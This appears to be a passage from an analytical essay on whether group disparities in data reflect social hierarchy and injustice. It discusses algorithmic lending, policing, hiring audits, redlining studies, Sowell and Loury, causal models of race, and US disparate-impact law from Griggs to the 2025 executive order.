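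These replies work well for cameras and drugs, but many algorithms use evidence that is harder to classify, such as criminal records, which are one of the main inputs to pretrial risk scores. Loi and colleagues think past offending could lose its predictive value in a just society, since the pressures that lead people to reoffend might disappear. Eidelson had taken the opposite view four years earlier, writing that criminal history would "surely" predict reoffending even without injustice. He was using almost the same distinction to argue that an objection like Hellman's has force only when a criterion is useful because of injustice.

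One difficulty is that past injustice may explain only part of the value of a piece of evidence. Loi and colleagues cite an estimate that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighborhoods as in white ones. Suppose that without segregation the worst-affected neighborhoods would have one and a half times the crime of the others. Historical data would still help the police, but much less. Loi and colleagues say that such data fail their test because the data's value depends "at least in part" on unjust policies. Most facts about people's homes, jobs and incomes will also fail if any dependence is enough, but very little will fail if evidence passes whenever it would keep some value without the injustice.

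People also have to agree on what to remove. In the lending example from the previous section, some borrowers kept up their payments because their parents sent them $3,000. Nozick would leave honestly acquired gifts in the just world, and a luck egalitarian would probably remove their effects. A lender would therefore infer different things from a good payment record in their two worlds, and Nozick and the luck egalitarian could disagree about whether the record passes the test. The test helps people who share a theory of injustice apply it to evidence, but it can't replace the theory.

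Amy's case raises a different problem, because in a world without domestic abuse nobody would have a history of abuse, and there would be no evidence to assess. If the insurer's file still recorded the abuse, the injustice would not be absent. Loi and colleagues designed the test for structural injustice, and it may not suit a wrong that one person does to another.

### How far the duty reaches and who pays

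If past discrimination affected Darnell's pay, health, credit and marriage prospects, almost any reason for refusing him a loan is partly an effect of injustice. The same could be true of millions of other applicants. Hellman can reply that the duty is only one reason among others, but if it counts against nearly every refusal, it gives a lender little help in deciding which refusals to reconsider.

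In *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, Hellman proposes a narrower rule for American constitutional law. When a state wants to use sex to predict something, courts should ask why sex predicts it. If past injustice is the likely reason, they should presume that the state may not use sex for that prediction. The rule's scope is clear because it covers one trait that the state uses openly. It would not apply to a private lender whose model uses income.

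Somebody also has to pay when a decision maker ignores accurate information. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 20 have suffered abuse. Its expected cost is $500 a year for each of the 20 and $200 for each of the others, or $206,000 in total. If it charges everyone the same $206, each of the 20 pays $294 less than their expected cost, and each of the other 980 pays $6 more. A competitor can then offer the 980 a policy for $200, and if they all leave, the first insurer has to charge the remaining 20 the full $500. Hellman therefore thinks a law binding all insurers may be necessary. She cites a 2015 count of forty-two American states with laws against at least some insurance discrimination toward victims of domestic violence.

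The burden is harder to spread in policing. If a city stops using historical crime data and crime rises, the victims are likely to live in the neighborhoods that the change was supposed to protect. Loi and colleagues note that some people defend both of the policing systems they discuss by arguing that more police can mean less crime and fewer victims in those neighborhoods. Evidence that fails the test calls for greater caution but is not banned, so it seems a city could still weigh any reduction in crime against the unfairness.

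Eidelson doubts that hiring slightly less qualified applicants helps the right people. It helps those who were already close to getting the job. The worst-off people are seldom among them, and might gain more if the employer kept its criteria and gave them the money it saved.

Hellman hopes that machine learning can reduce these costs. A lender could have its software look for traits that predict repayment about as well as income does but have less to do with past discrimination. Rent and utility payments might qualify, though discrimination can make those harder to pay too. If the lender finds such traits, it can use them with little loss of accuracy. Hellman says that finding none would show how much the lender's use of its data risks compounding past injustice.

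## From a group disparity to a finding of social hierarchy

A lender who wants to avoid compounding past injustice has to know which of its applicants' traits come from injustice. The first step of Green's flowchart requires a similar judgement about whether the disparities in the data reflect social hierarchy. A gap in pay or repayment isn't enough to establish this, because a hierarchy is a lasting ranking of groups. Anyone who infers a hierarchy from a gap is also making claims about what caused the gap, how long it has lasted, and how people regard the worse-off group.

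### Splitting a pay gap

Economists often start by asking how much of a gap remains between people with similar qualifications. A standard method, which Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder made popular in 1973, splits the difference in average pay between two groups into two parts:

gap = (X̄A − X̄B)βA + X̄B(βA − βB)

Here X̄ is a group's average years of schooling and β is the hourly pay associated with each year. Suppose group A averages 14 years and earns $2.00 an hour for each year, while group B averages 12 years and earns $1.90. Average hourly pay is then $28.00 in A and $22.80 in B, a gap of $5.20. The difference in schooling accounts for (14 − 12) × $2.00 = $4.00 of the gap, which economists call the explained part. The difference in pay per year of schooling accounts for the remaining 12 × ($2.00 − $1.90) = $1.20, the unexplained part.

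Valuing the two extra years at B's rate instead of A's would change the split slightly, to $3.80 explained and $1.40 unexplained.

Calling the $4.00 "explained" means only that it goes along with a difference in schooling, but some people take it to mean innocent. Econlib (2008) lists conclusions of the economist Thomas Sowell that another economist, Herbert Gintis, had endorsed. One is that discrimination does not cause the income gap between Black and white Americans, because their incomes are virtually equal after correcting for IQ, education, experience and other variables. By this reasoning, employers in the example pay people for their schooling, and at most $1.20 of the gap could be their fault.

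Others ask why group B has two fewer years of school. If the state spent less on B's schools, or B's teenagers dropped out because they expected employers to ignore their diplomas, the $4.00 is what a hierarchy would produce. Loi and colleagues describe a similar split over crime data, where conservatives point out that police algorithms follow the crime and progressives ask why the crime is concentrated where it is. Both sides can accept every figure in the pay example. If injustice cost group B one of the two missing years, then injustice accounts for $2.00 of the explained part, but the decomposition is consistent with its accounting for any amount from nothing to the full $4.00.

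The unexplained part is also ambiguous. B's schools may have taught less each year, or B's members may have studied subjects that pay less, in which case employers may have treated everybody alike. But controlling for more factors can also hide discrimination. Suppose a company employs 100 people from each group and pays managers $40 an hour and clerks $20. It has made 50 people from A managers but only 10 from B, so average pay is $30 in A and $22 in B. Job title explains the entire $8 gap, because managers all earn the same and so do clerks, but the whole gap is still discrimination if the company promoted people from A because it preferred them.

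### Applicants who don't exist

In an audit experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications and choose at random which ones carry, for example, a Black-sounding name. Other differences between the applications, including qualifications, then average out, so a gap in replies must come from how employers react to the names.

In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) report an unusually large audit in which they sent almost 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 big companies. They planned to apply for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send eight applications for each job, in four pairs. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black first name and the other a distinctively white one, meaning that over 90 percent of people with that name were of that race.

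Employers contacted about 25 percent of applicants with white names within 30 days and about 23 percent of those with Black names. The estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. It means that white applicants got about 9 percent more callbacks, whereas a review of earlier American audits found that they typically got 36 percent more. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large companies may discriminate less than others.

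Companies differed widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations among the companies identified to 5 percent. Gaps were nearly the same whichever outside firm's software ran a company's hiring website, so screening algorithms probably did not cause the differences between companies. Gaps were much smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers.

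Names can signal class as well as race. Kline and colleagues checked whether employers treated different first names of the same race and sex differently, and found no clear sign that they did, although such names suggest different family backgrounds. The experiment can't show whether employers acted on dislike or on guesses about the average productivity of Black and white workers, but an applicant who never gets a call loses the same chance in either case.

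The size of the gap gives more reason for skepticism. At these rates, a white applicant needs about 4.0 applications on average to get one contact and a Black applicant about 4.3, so someone could accept that employers discriminate but doubt that the difference amounts to a social hierarchy. However, a small gap between invented applicants is compatible with a severe hierarchy among real ones. The experiment covers only the first reply to an application for an entry-level job, and as the researchers acknowledge, audits can miss bias that appears later in hiring. The experiment also gives Black and white applicants equal qualifications, for instance by drawing everyone's high school at random from public schools near the job. If Black and white children in fact go to schools of different quality, this removes one of the main ways in which a hierarchy would affect hiring.

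Audits of gender show the same limit. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) combined 85 audits from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 applications. Employers once favored men for male-dominated and gender-balanced jobs, but from 2009 onward that preference was gone and may have slightly reversed. Discrimination against men who applied for female-dominated jobs stayed about the same throughout. According to PsyPost's *Anti-women bias in job application outcomes has declined over time*, men's odds of a callback were 0.75 times women's in those jobs and 0.97 times women's in all the others.

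The researchers also asked 499 American adults and 312 scientists to predict the results. Both groups expected the decline but overestimated how much bias against women remained. This is a reason to be cautious about even experts' general impressions of how much discrimination there is.

An advantage for women in callbacks may not mean that the hierarchy of men over women has ended in hiring. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalyzed 57 audits and found that being a woman raised the chance of a callback by 1.2 percentage points on average. They warn that this doesn't put women on an equal footing, since industries dominated by women pay less. The Society Pages reports a similar caution from the sociologist Jill Yavorsky, who sent out 3,000 applications and notes that, once hired, men still tend to move ahead of women in every job category. A skeptic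 would attribute low pay in women's industries to the jobs women choose, while a critic would ask why those jobs pay less, and callback rates can't settle that dispute.

### Following one policy for seventy years

Historical studies can sometimes show where unequal qualifications or wealth came from. The best-known American case is redlining, the refusal of credit to people because of who lived in their neighborhood. Between 1935 and 1940 the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency, mapped 239 cities and graded their neighborhoods from A, the safest for lenders, to D, the riskiest, which it colored red. Race often decided the grade. Appraisers wrote that one red area in Tacoma, Washington, might have got a C if Black and "low class Foreign" families had not lived there.

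Neighborhoods marked red on the HOLC maps have done badly since, but many were already poor, so the maps may have recorded their problems rather than added to them. To find out which, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021), in *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, used census data from 1910 to 2010 to compare homes within a few blocks of each other on opposite sides of a line. They checked the results against similar places where HOLC had drawn no line. They also looked at lines that seemed arbitrary, perhaps drawn only because an appraiser needed to close a shape on the map, and where the two sides had been alike before the maps.

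Another test compared cities with slightly more than 40,000 people to cities with slightly fewer, because HOLC mapped only cities of at least that size. The comparison doesn't depend on where appraisers drew the lines, so it deals with the worry that they were simply good at predicting which blocks would decline.

All of these comparisons suggest that the maps did harm. Home ownership, house values and rents fell on the lower-graded side, and segregation grew until about 1970 or 1980. Between 1950 and 1980, the maps could account for 15 to 30 percent of the gap in home ownership between D and C neighborhoods and 40 percent of the gap in house values. These are large shares for one program, though most of both gaps would still have other causes.

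The effects on housing were even larger along the lines between C and B neighborhoods, where almost no Black people had lived on either side. Losing access to credit evidently hurt white neighborhoods too, which complicates the racial interpretation and fits explanations that put class before race. But HOLC's description of grade C included "infiltration of a lower grade population", so fear of who might move in could lower a neighborhood's grade before anyone did.

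A more serious objection is that these may be the wrong maps. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that HOLC lent widely in the neighborhoods it later colored red. A different agency, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), refused to insure mortgages in the low-income urban neighborhoods where most urban Black Americans lived. It did this from the start, before HOLC drew its maps, and hardly changed afterwards. According to NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*, Black households received about 4.5 percent of HOLC's loans but about 2.5 percent of private mortgages, and HOLC did not release the maps to private lenders. Fishback told Governing that researchers are "using the wrong boundaries" when they study the edges of HOLC's zones.

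Aaronson and colleagues reply that the board overseeing HOLC taught lenders to make similar maps. If lenders drew their lines along slightly different streets, comparing the two sides of HOLC's lines would understate the harm of redlining in general. Aaronson and colleagues concede that probably nobody will ever know how many lenders used HOLC's maps.

This dispute gives skeptics only limited support, because both sides describe a federal housing system that kept credit from Black neighborhoods and disagree about which agency's decisions did the damage. It does make the estimates of 15 to 40 percent less secure as measurements of the harm done by racial exclusion. Those estimates also concern neighborhoods, and most of the people affected have since died or moved. A follow-up study, *The Long-Run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children* (Aaronson, Hartley and colleagues, 2023), linked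 children in the 1940 census to their tax records from the 1970s and their answers to the 2000 census. In preliminary results from a 2019 conference paper of the same title, growing up in the lowest-graded areas reduced schooling and income and increased poverty.

### Measuring places instead of people

Machine learning researchers usually look for unfairness by comparing people of different races or sexes. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) proposes measuring people's surroundings as well. It defines a social determinant as a variable that meets three conditions. First, the variable must describe a context people share, such as a neighborhood or a school. Second, social forces such as public spending must explain much of its variation between places. Third, if the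 variable is an average over an area's residents, the area's boundary must not depend on who those residents are.

School funding per pupil in a zip code qualifies, and so does the zip code's racial makeup. The zip code itself does not, because it is only a label, though it may stand in for real conditions. A state can improve the schools in a zip code but not the zip code itself. The racial makeup of a HOLC district does not qualify because appraisers drew the district around the race of its residents. Tang and colleagues class it as a proxy for race.

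They then show that an audit comparing women only by race, such as Black women with white women, would miss gaps within each group. Among Black women in California, median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. In the records of a health system that applied one screening guideline everywhere, the median age at first breast cancer screening differed by nearly five years between white women in poorer areas and those in richer areas.

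The income figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The index of deprivation ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, so low incomes help to put an area in the most deprived group. Women who earn more can also move to less deprived areas. The screening gap is more informative, but Tang and colleagues make no causal claim from their simulations, and a skeptic could attribute the gap to differences in the women's health or preferences.

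Tang and colleagues also built a model of college admissions in which a college reserves seats by race. White applicants from a poor region, who went to the same bad schools as their Black neighbors, then compete with richer white applicants for fewer seats. The model assumes that, within a region, race is unrelated to how well prepared applicants are. They chose this assumption for simplicity and accept that discrimination inside schools matters too. But it decides part of the question in advance, because the model cannot represent a racial hierarchy that works within a single classroom.

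The second condition in the definition raises a similar problem. To call school funding a social determinant, one must already believe that social forces explain much of the variation in it. That is easy to accept here, but conservatives and progressives disagree about what causes a neighborhood's "collective values", which Tang and colleagues also give as an example.

### Sowell on expecting equality

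Sowell rejects the inference from disparity to discrimination. He thinks unequal outcomes are normal even where everyone is treated alike, so a gap needs no special explanation. In his view, the inference rests on a "seemingly invincible fallacy", the belief that groups would have roughly equal outcomes if nobody treated them unfairly and they did not differ genetically. Williams (2019) quotes the full definition in *Discrimination and Disparities II*.

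Reviewing Sowell's book for the Independent Institute, Ben O'Neill explains that success in many fields depends on having several prerequisites at once, so small differences between groups can lead to large differences in results. Suppose a career has five prerequisites, and people in group A have a 90 percent chance of having each one, compared with 80 percent in group B. If the chances are independent, 59 percent of A will have all five (0.9 to the fifth power), but only 33 percent of B. Group A would then qualify at nearly twice the rate of group B even if nobody in the field itself discriminated.

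Sowell backs this up with cases that bias can't easily explain. In a 2023 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that among National Merit finalists from five-child families, more than half are the first-born and only 6 percent are the fifth-born. The siblings share the same parents and home. He also cited six American counties that are at least 90 percent white and had lower family incomes than Black Americans for half a century. His third example was the poverty rate of Black married couples, which has stayed under 10 percent for more than 25 years, while the national rate has not.

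Law & Liberty's *Spock versus the Social Justice Warriors* notes that Sowell grants discrimination a role in group disparities but thinks it can't be the whole explanation, since many oppressed minorities have prospered. He also distinguishes judging a person by individual facts from judging a person by their group. O'Neill gives his example that employers who check every applicant's criminal record tend to hire more young Black men than employers who don't, presumably because the others guess who has a record. This is a good argument for some algorithms, since a model with accurate information about the applicant may leave less room for guesses based on race.

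These cases vary in quality. Birth order shows that broadly equal treatment can produce unequal results, though parents may well treat a first child differently from a fifth. The white counties show that people can be poor without facing racism, which hardly anybody disputes. The marriage figure compares Black married couples with all Americans, including single parents and people who live alone. A comparison with white married couples would be more useful. Couples with steady incomes are also more likely to marry and stay married, so marriage may be partly a result of escaping poverty.

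As for minorities that prospered, The New York Review of Books' *Thomas Sowell* describes how Sowell's *Ethnic America* traces the discrimination faced and progress made by the Irish, Jews, Chinese, Japanese and others. A critic can answer that discrimination differs in kind. Members of a group can go elsewhere if a few employers refuse to hire them, but not if nearly every employer, school and lender turns them away. Kline and colleagues similarly say their results matter partly because they show how easily Black workers could avoid the companies that discriminate most.

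Sowell's main argument shows that a gap does not prove a hierarchy, but it can still be evidence of one, to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose a gap of a certain size appears in 90 percent of societies with a racial hierarchy and in 60 percent of societies without one. Finding the gap should multiply the odds of a hierarchy by 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who first thought a hierarchy 50 percent likely would move to 60 percent, while someone who began at 10 percent would move only to about 14 percent. Sowell is in effect arguing that the 60 percent figure should be close to 90, in which case the gap would be almost no evidence of a hierarchy.

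That is plausible for one gap in one occupation. It is less plausible when a group lags in wealth, housing, schooling and health together, and the country has a documented policy of excluding that group. But if poor schooling caused all the other gaps, they are not separate pieces of evidence, and multiplying the odds for each would be a mistake.

Sowell uses the argument to warn against government attempts to close gaps. Doleac (2021), in *A Review of Thomas Sowell's Discrimination and Disparities*, is considerably more hopeful about what governments can do, and wants more experiments to find out which policies work. One could accept Sowell's view of what a gap proves and still agree with Doleac on policy.

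### Loury on bias and development

The economist Glenn Loury agrees that a gap alone proves little, but he draws a different lesson, that people respond to a disparity only when they combine it with a theory of its cause, which they may not know they have. In *Racial Stigma* (2005), he points out that boys outnumber girls among top mathematics students and men far outnumber women in jail. Most people see only the first gap as a social problem, because they assume that men are more inclined to crime by nature or deep habit.

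Loury uses the example of taxi drivers who avoid young Black men because they fear robbery to illustrate how such a theory can go wrong. Many honest passengers give up on taxis when the wait gets too long, but a robber needs only one taxi to stop, so he is more likely to keep waiting. Suppose 1,000 young Black men want taxis and ten of them are robbers, the same 1 percent rate as in every other group. If 800 of the honest men and two of the robbers give up, 198 men are left, including eight robbers. Robbers now make up about 4 percent of those still waiting, so the drivers' avoidance has produced the higher risk they feared.

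A model trained on those rides would correctly predict a higher risk for young Black passengers. Someone who looked only at its accuracy might conclude that young Black men are less honest, though in the example they are as honest as everyone else. Loury calls a difference like this endogenous, meaning that the system of interactions produces it, and thinks Americans are especially likely to mistake such differences for faults in Black people. The example shows that this can happen, but not that any particular gap in crime or repayment arose this way, so a skeptic can fairly ask for evidence in each case.

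Loury also distinguishes two ways in which race can hold people back. Reward bias is unfair treatment in formal dealings, such as a lower wage for the same skills. Development bias blocks access to what people need to acquire skills, much of which comes through family, friends and neighbors and cannot be bought. Loury (2019), *Why Does Racial Inequality Persist?*, calls these discrimination "in contract" and "in contact". Loury believes the second kind now matters more.

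In the pay example, reward bias would appear mostly in the unexplained $1.20 and development bias in the $4.00. A good audit could find no reward bias even if development bias were severe. Anyone who accepts Loury's account can therefore agree with Sowell about employers and still conclude that there is a racial hierarchy.

Loury's recommendations and emphasis have changed over the years. In the 2005 essay, he asks the American public to take responsibility for the Black urban poor, without requiring proof of a specific causal chain. In the 2019 report, he contrasts a "bias narrative", in which white racism is to blame, with a "development narrative", in which Black Americans have more responsibility for changing patterns of behavior such as crime and births outside marriage. He allows that past discrimination may be the ultimate source of these patterns, but says that data can almost never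 settle this convincingly and that reversing the patterns matters more.

Critics can use Loury's earlier theory against the later one. If Americans are prone to blame Black people for differences that the whole system produces, a report that stresses Black behavior may encourage the same mistake. Loury could answer that injustice can start a pattern that only the people who live with it can change. This seems right about some family decisions, but less so about neighborhoods that federal housing policy helped make poor.

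Other economists look for causes that recur across countries. *Caste, class, race, and inequality* (2025) introduces stratification economics, which explains lasting gaps by how group identity and class combine. The histories behind the gaps differ between countries, but some of the same factors seem to sustain them, which would make it harder to attribute each gap to one group's culture. Sowell also compares countries, but concludes that unequal outcomes are normal everywhere. A pattern found in many countries could mean that hierarchies are common or that gaps can arise without them, so comparing more countries will not settle the question without evidence about the causes in each.

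### Whether race can be switched on and off

Francis, Hardy and Jones (2022) survey the work of Black economists and find that one recurring theme is that race is endogenous, meaning that social and economic conditions help determine what a race is and who belongs to it. This is a problem for any method that treats race as a fixed trait and estimates its effects.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have developed the objection furthest, together and separately. Many tests for discrimination rely on a causal diagram. For example, arrows might run from race to schooling, from schooling to pay, and directly from race to pay. To measure the direct effect of race on pay, the analyst imagines changing a person's race but not their schooling. The diagram makes sense only if race and schooling are separate things, so that one can change without the other.

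Kohler-Hausmann and Hu deny that race is separate from the social conditions that come with it. On their view, being Black in the United States partly consists in having a certain social position, including where a person is likely to live and how strangers respond to them. In roughly the same way, moving diagonally is part of what it is to be a bishop in chess, not an effect of being one, so it makes no sense to ask how a bishop would do if it moved like a rook but kept the rest of its role. Loi and colleagues summarize the objection as the claim that race is "constitutive of the social conditions" to which an algorithm responds.

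If they are right, subtracting the $4.00 for schooling does not isolate the effect of race, because schooling is not a separate cause. Deciding which differences to hold constant involves a view about what race is and how people ought to treat one another. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that calling something discrimination is always partly a moral judgement.

Researchers who use causal models have several answers. One is that an audit changes what employers perceive, not anybody's race. Kline and colleagues describe their own study this way, and Galos and Coppock define discrimination as the causal effect of learning an applicant's gender. That comparison is clear because an employer can either learn a name or not. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 to treat race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of things like name, dialect, neighborhood and wealth, some of which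 researchers can vary one at a time.

In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson proposed asking how much of a gap would remain if something other than race changed, such as the conditions in which children grow up. In the pay example, that means asking what group B would earn with 14 years of schooling. Tang and colleagues focus on social determinants for a similar reason. They argue that the effect of race in a causal diagram doesn't show what would happen if a state changed its school funding, even if the diagram includes school funding as a step between race and income.

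These answers preserve much of the evidence. Employers contacted fewer applicants with Black names, whatever race turns out to be. But the objection still applies to how people interpret such a result. Kline and colleagues reasonably drew every applicant's high school from the same list, but that choice also decided what would count as treating Black and white applicants alike. The objection may apply more strongly to Tang and colleagues, who say their definition separates race from neighborhood conditions "cleanly", because for Kohler-Hausmann and Hu those conditions may be part of what race is.

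The objection also counts against skeptics. Someone who says that the racial pay gap disappears after controlling for education has assumed that education is not part of what race is. But if being ranked lower is part of the meaning of "Black", no study could find a racial gap without a hierarchy, because the hierarchy would be there by definition. Defenders of Kohler-Hausmann and Hu need to show that the category has this meaning in a particular time and place, which takes ordinary evidence about laws, housing and how people behave.

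### What more data could settle

Some of these disputes have lasted because nobody has done the right study yet. Researchers could extend audits past the first phone call, perhaps by sending trained actors to interviews, and repeat them every few years to see whether bias against Black names is fading as bias against women's names did. More complete loan files from the 1930s, if such files survive, might show whose maps lenders followed. A city could test the taxi story by having an app assign passengers to drivers who can't refuse them, then checking whether the difference in robbery rates shrinks. And if a state equalized its school budgets, economists could measure how much of the $4.00 went away.

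In City Journal's *Bias Narrative v. Development Narrative*, Loury says that several accounts of racial inequality can fit the same facts, which leaves "an inescapable element of choice" in how people tell the story. He may overstate the limits of the evidence, because accounts that fit the existing facts can still make different predictions. For example, hiding applicants' names should narrow the pay gap considerably if employer bias causes most of it, but should have little effect if development does.

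But suppose studies showed that all of the pay gap comes from schooling, and that group B has less schooling because its parents are poorer. People could accept these results and still interpret them differently, depending on what they think a group is. Those who think of a group as a set of individuals who share a label will see children with poor parents, some of them in group A, and will want to help those children regardless of label. Others, including MacKinnon, think of a group as a position in a ranking, and will see the ranking passing from parents to children.

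The same difficulty arises when Sowell uses poor white counties as a comparison in which racism is absent. Someone who thinks Americans have long looked down on "hillbillies" could accept the same income figures and count the people in these counties as another group at the bottom of a hierarchy. Collecting more income data wouldn't settle which groups to compare. Evidence about contempt, exclusion and political power would help, and so might residents' testimony, but someone would still have to judge how much of it is enough to establish a hierarchy.

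## How governments set the standard of proof

Courts must decide cases even when it is uncertain whether a gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy. They use rules that assign the burden of proof, and whoever has that burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive. These rules can decide the case, because part of the cause of a gap in pay or loan repayment is usually unknown. In American law, the evidence mostly concerns what a particular employer, lender or landlord did, while in Indian law it concerns a caste's position in society, which a government commission once scored out of 22.

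### Griggs and the three steps

For years the Duke Power Company in North Carolina employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any other operating department. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, made that illegal in July 1965. New employees already needed a high school diploma to work outside the labor department. On the day the law took effect, the company also began requiring them to pass two aptitude tests.

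Neither the diploma requirement nor the two tests mentioned race. But according to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In another case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had found that 58 percent of white applicants and 6 percent of Black applicants passed a set of tests that included the company's two. White employees hired without diplomas before the company had these rules were doing their jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

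The Court noted that Black workers had long received an inferior education in segregated schools, which is what Loury calls development bias. Duke Power did not run the schools, but the Court still made the company justify its requirements. However, a test that measured the ability to do the job would have been lawful, no matter how unequal the schools were. *Griggs* therefore does not go as far as Hellman's duty not to compound injustice, which can count against even an accurate criterion.

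In 1989 the Court made these cases harder to win by leaving plaintiffs to prove that an employer had no good business reason. Congress reversed that part of the decision in 1991 and wrote the steps into Title VII:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
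3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

Suppose a warehouse company ranks job applicants with software that factors in how far they live from the warehouse. A rejected applicant shows that the software selects fewer Black applicants. The company answers with records showing that high scorers stay longer in the job. The applicant then shows that the software predicts just as well without the distance, and that leaving it out halves the racial gap in selection. The company loses the case if it refuses to change the software.

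### The four-fifths rule

The statute doesn't say how large a disparity has to be. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Each group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. If one group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

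Say 200 white people and 100 Black people apply to the warehouse, which hires 100 of the white applicants and 35 of the Black ones. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent. The ratio is 35/50, or 0.70, so the software fails. The ratio would have reached 0.80 if the company had hired five more Black applicants.

The guidelines allow exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if there were few applicants. But the ratio is still a poor guide to discrimination. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted 23 percent of applications with Black names and 25 percent of those with white names. The ratio is 0.92, which passes easily, even though the names caused the difference.

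The result also depends on whether one compares success rates or failure rates. If 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another pass a screening test, the ratio of pass rates is again 0.92. But the failure rates are 2 percent and 10 percent, so members of the second group are five times as likely to fail.

The ratio is popular in software audits, probably because it is easy to calculate. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to publish such ratios by race and sex but sets no minimum, so an employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.5.

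### Proving the cause

Mary Louis could probably have used her voucher to rent in some buildings financed by tax credits, which state agencies award to developers of low-income housing. In Texas, a nonprofit complained that the state's agency approved too many such projects in Black parts of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 percent of the proposed units in areas that were less than 10 percent white, compared with 37.4 percent in areas that were at least 90 percent white.

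In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act, under which Louis later sued, allows disparate impact claims. But it added what Justice Kennedy called a "robust causality requirement". A plaintiff must show not just a disparity but a policy of the defendant's that caused it. The Texas case went back to a trial judge, who dismissed it in 2016 because Inclusive Communities had not identified such a policy.

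Justice Thomas went further in his dissent, citing Sowell and arguing that courts should not presume an institution guilty of discrimination just because a neutral practice produces a racial disparity.

Causality should be easier to prove for a computed score than for an agency's judgement about dozens of building projects. An expert can run the same applicants through the software with and without a given input and measure what changes. But the expert needs access to the software, and companies like SafeRent keep their formulas secret. Under a strict causality rule, a plaintiff may need the formula to get past the first stage of a lawsuit but be unable to obtain it until afterward.

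### When a government wants to use race

American courts demand more evidence when a public body wants to treat people differently by race to repair past wrongs. In the 1980s, Richmond, Virginia, required its main construction contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. Half of Richmond's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67 percent of the city's main construction contracts over five years.

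The Supreme Court struck down the program in *City of Richmond v. J.A. Croson Co.* (1989), holding that the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that remedial action was necessary. Justice O'Connor wrote that the city should have compared minority firms' share of the contracts with their share of qualified firms, not with the Black share of the population. A court could infer discrimination if minority firms won under 1 percent of the work but made up 10 percent of qualified contractors, though not if they made up only 1 percent.

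O'Connor accepted that past discrimination in education and the economy might explain why there were few Black contractors, but pointed out that career choices might explain it too. Justice Marshall replied in dissent that comparing contracts with population was appropriate if the question was whether past discrimination still kept people out of a tight-knit trade. The choice of comparison largely decides the outcome, because O'Connor's comparison with qualified contractors can show whether a city ignores them but not whether society stops Black people from becoming contractors.

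The Court extended the same standard to employers in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). On a promotion exam for fire lieutenants in New Haven, Connecticut, 58 percent of white candidates passed and 32 percent of Black candidates did, a ratio of 0.54. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that, besides the exam's failure under the four-fifths rule, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused a better alternative.

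The Court did not object to employers considering race while they design a test, before anyone takes it. This suggests that a company using software is safer looking for a fairer model before it scores real applicants than discarding scores afterwards. The distinction is less clear when companies retrain their models every month.

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not consider race in admissions. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that reducing the effects of societal discrimination is not a compelling enough interest to justify treating people differently by race. He did allow remedies for "specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute". Justice Jackson, dissenting, described at length racial gaps in wealth and health and the laws that had helped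 produce them.

Jackson and Roberts disagreed less about those facts than about what a government may do because of them. Even if a university proved that its applicants' grades reflect a racial hierarchy, it could not add points for race. So in the United States, someone who answers yes to Green's questions has good reason to look for remedies that don't sort people by race. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives.

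### The federal government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" through Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). Trump argued that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and all but forces businesses to balance their workforces by race. He ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and told the Attorney General to review state laws as well.

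"Near insurmountable" is hard to reconcile with the Texas case, where the plaintiff had supporting statistics and lost. The worry about racial balancing is more serious. An employer who can't predict whether a court will accept its hiring test can avoid the risk by hiring in the right racial proportions, and the Supreme Court has repeatedly warned of this.

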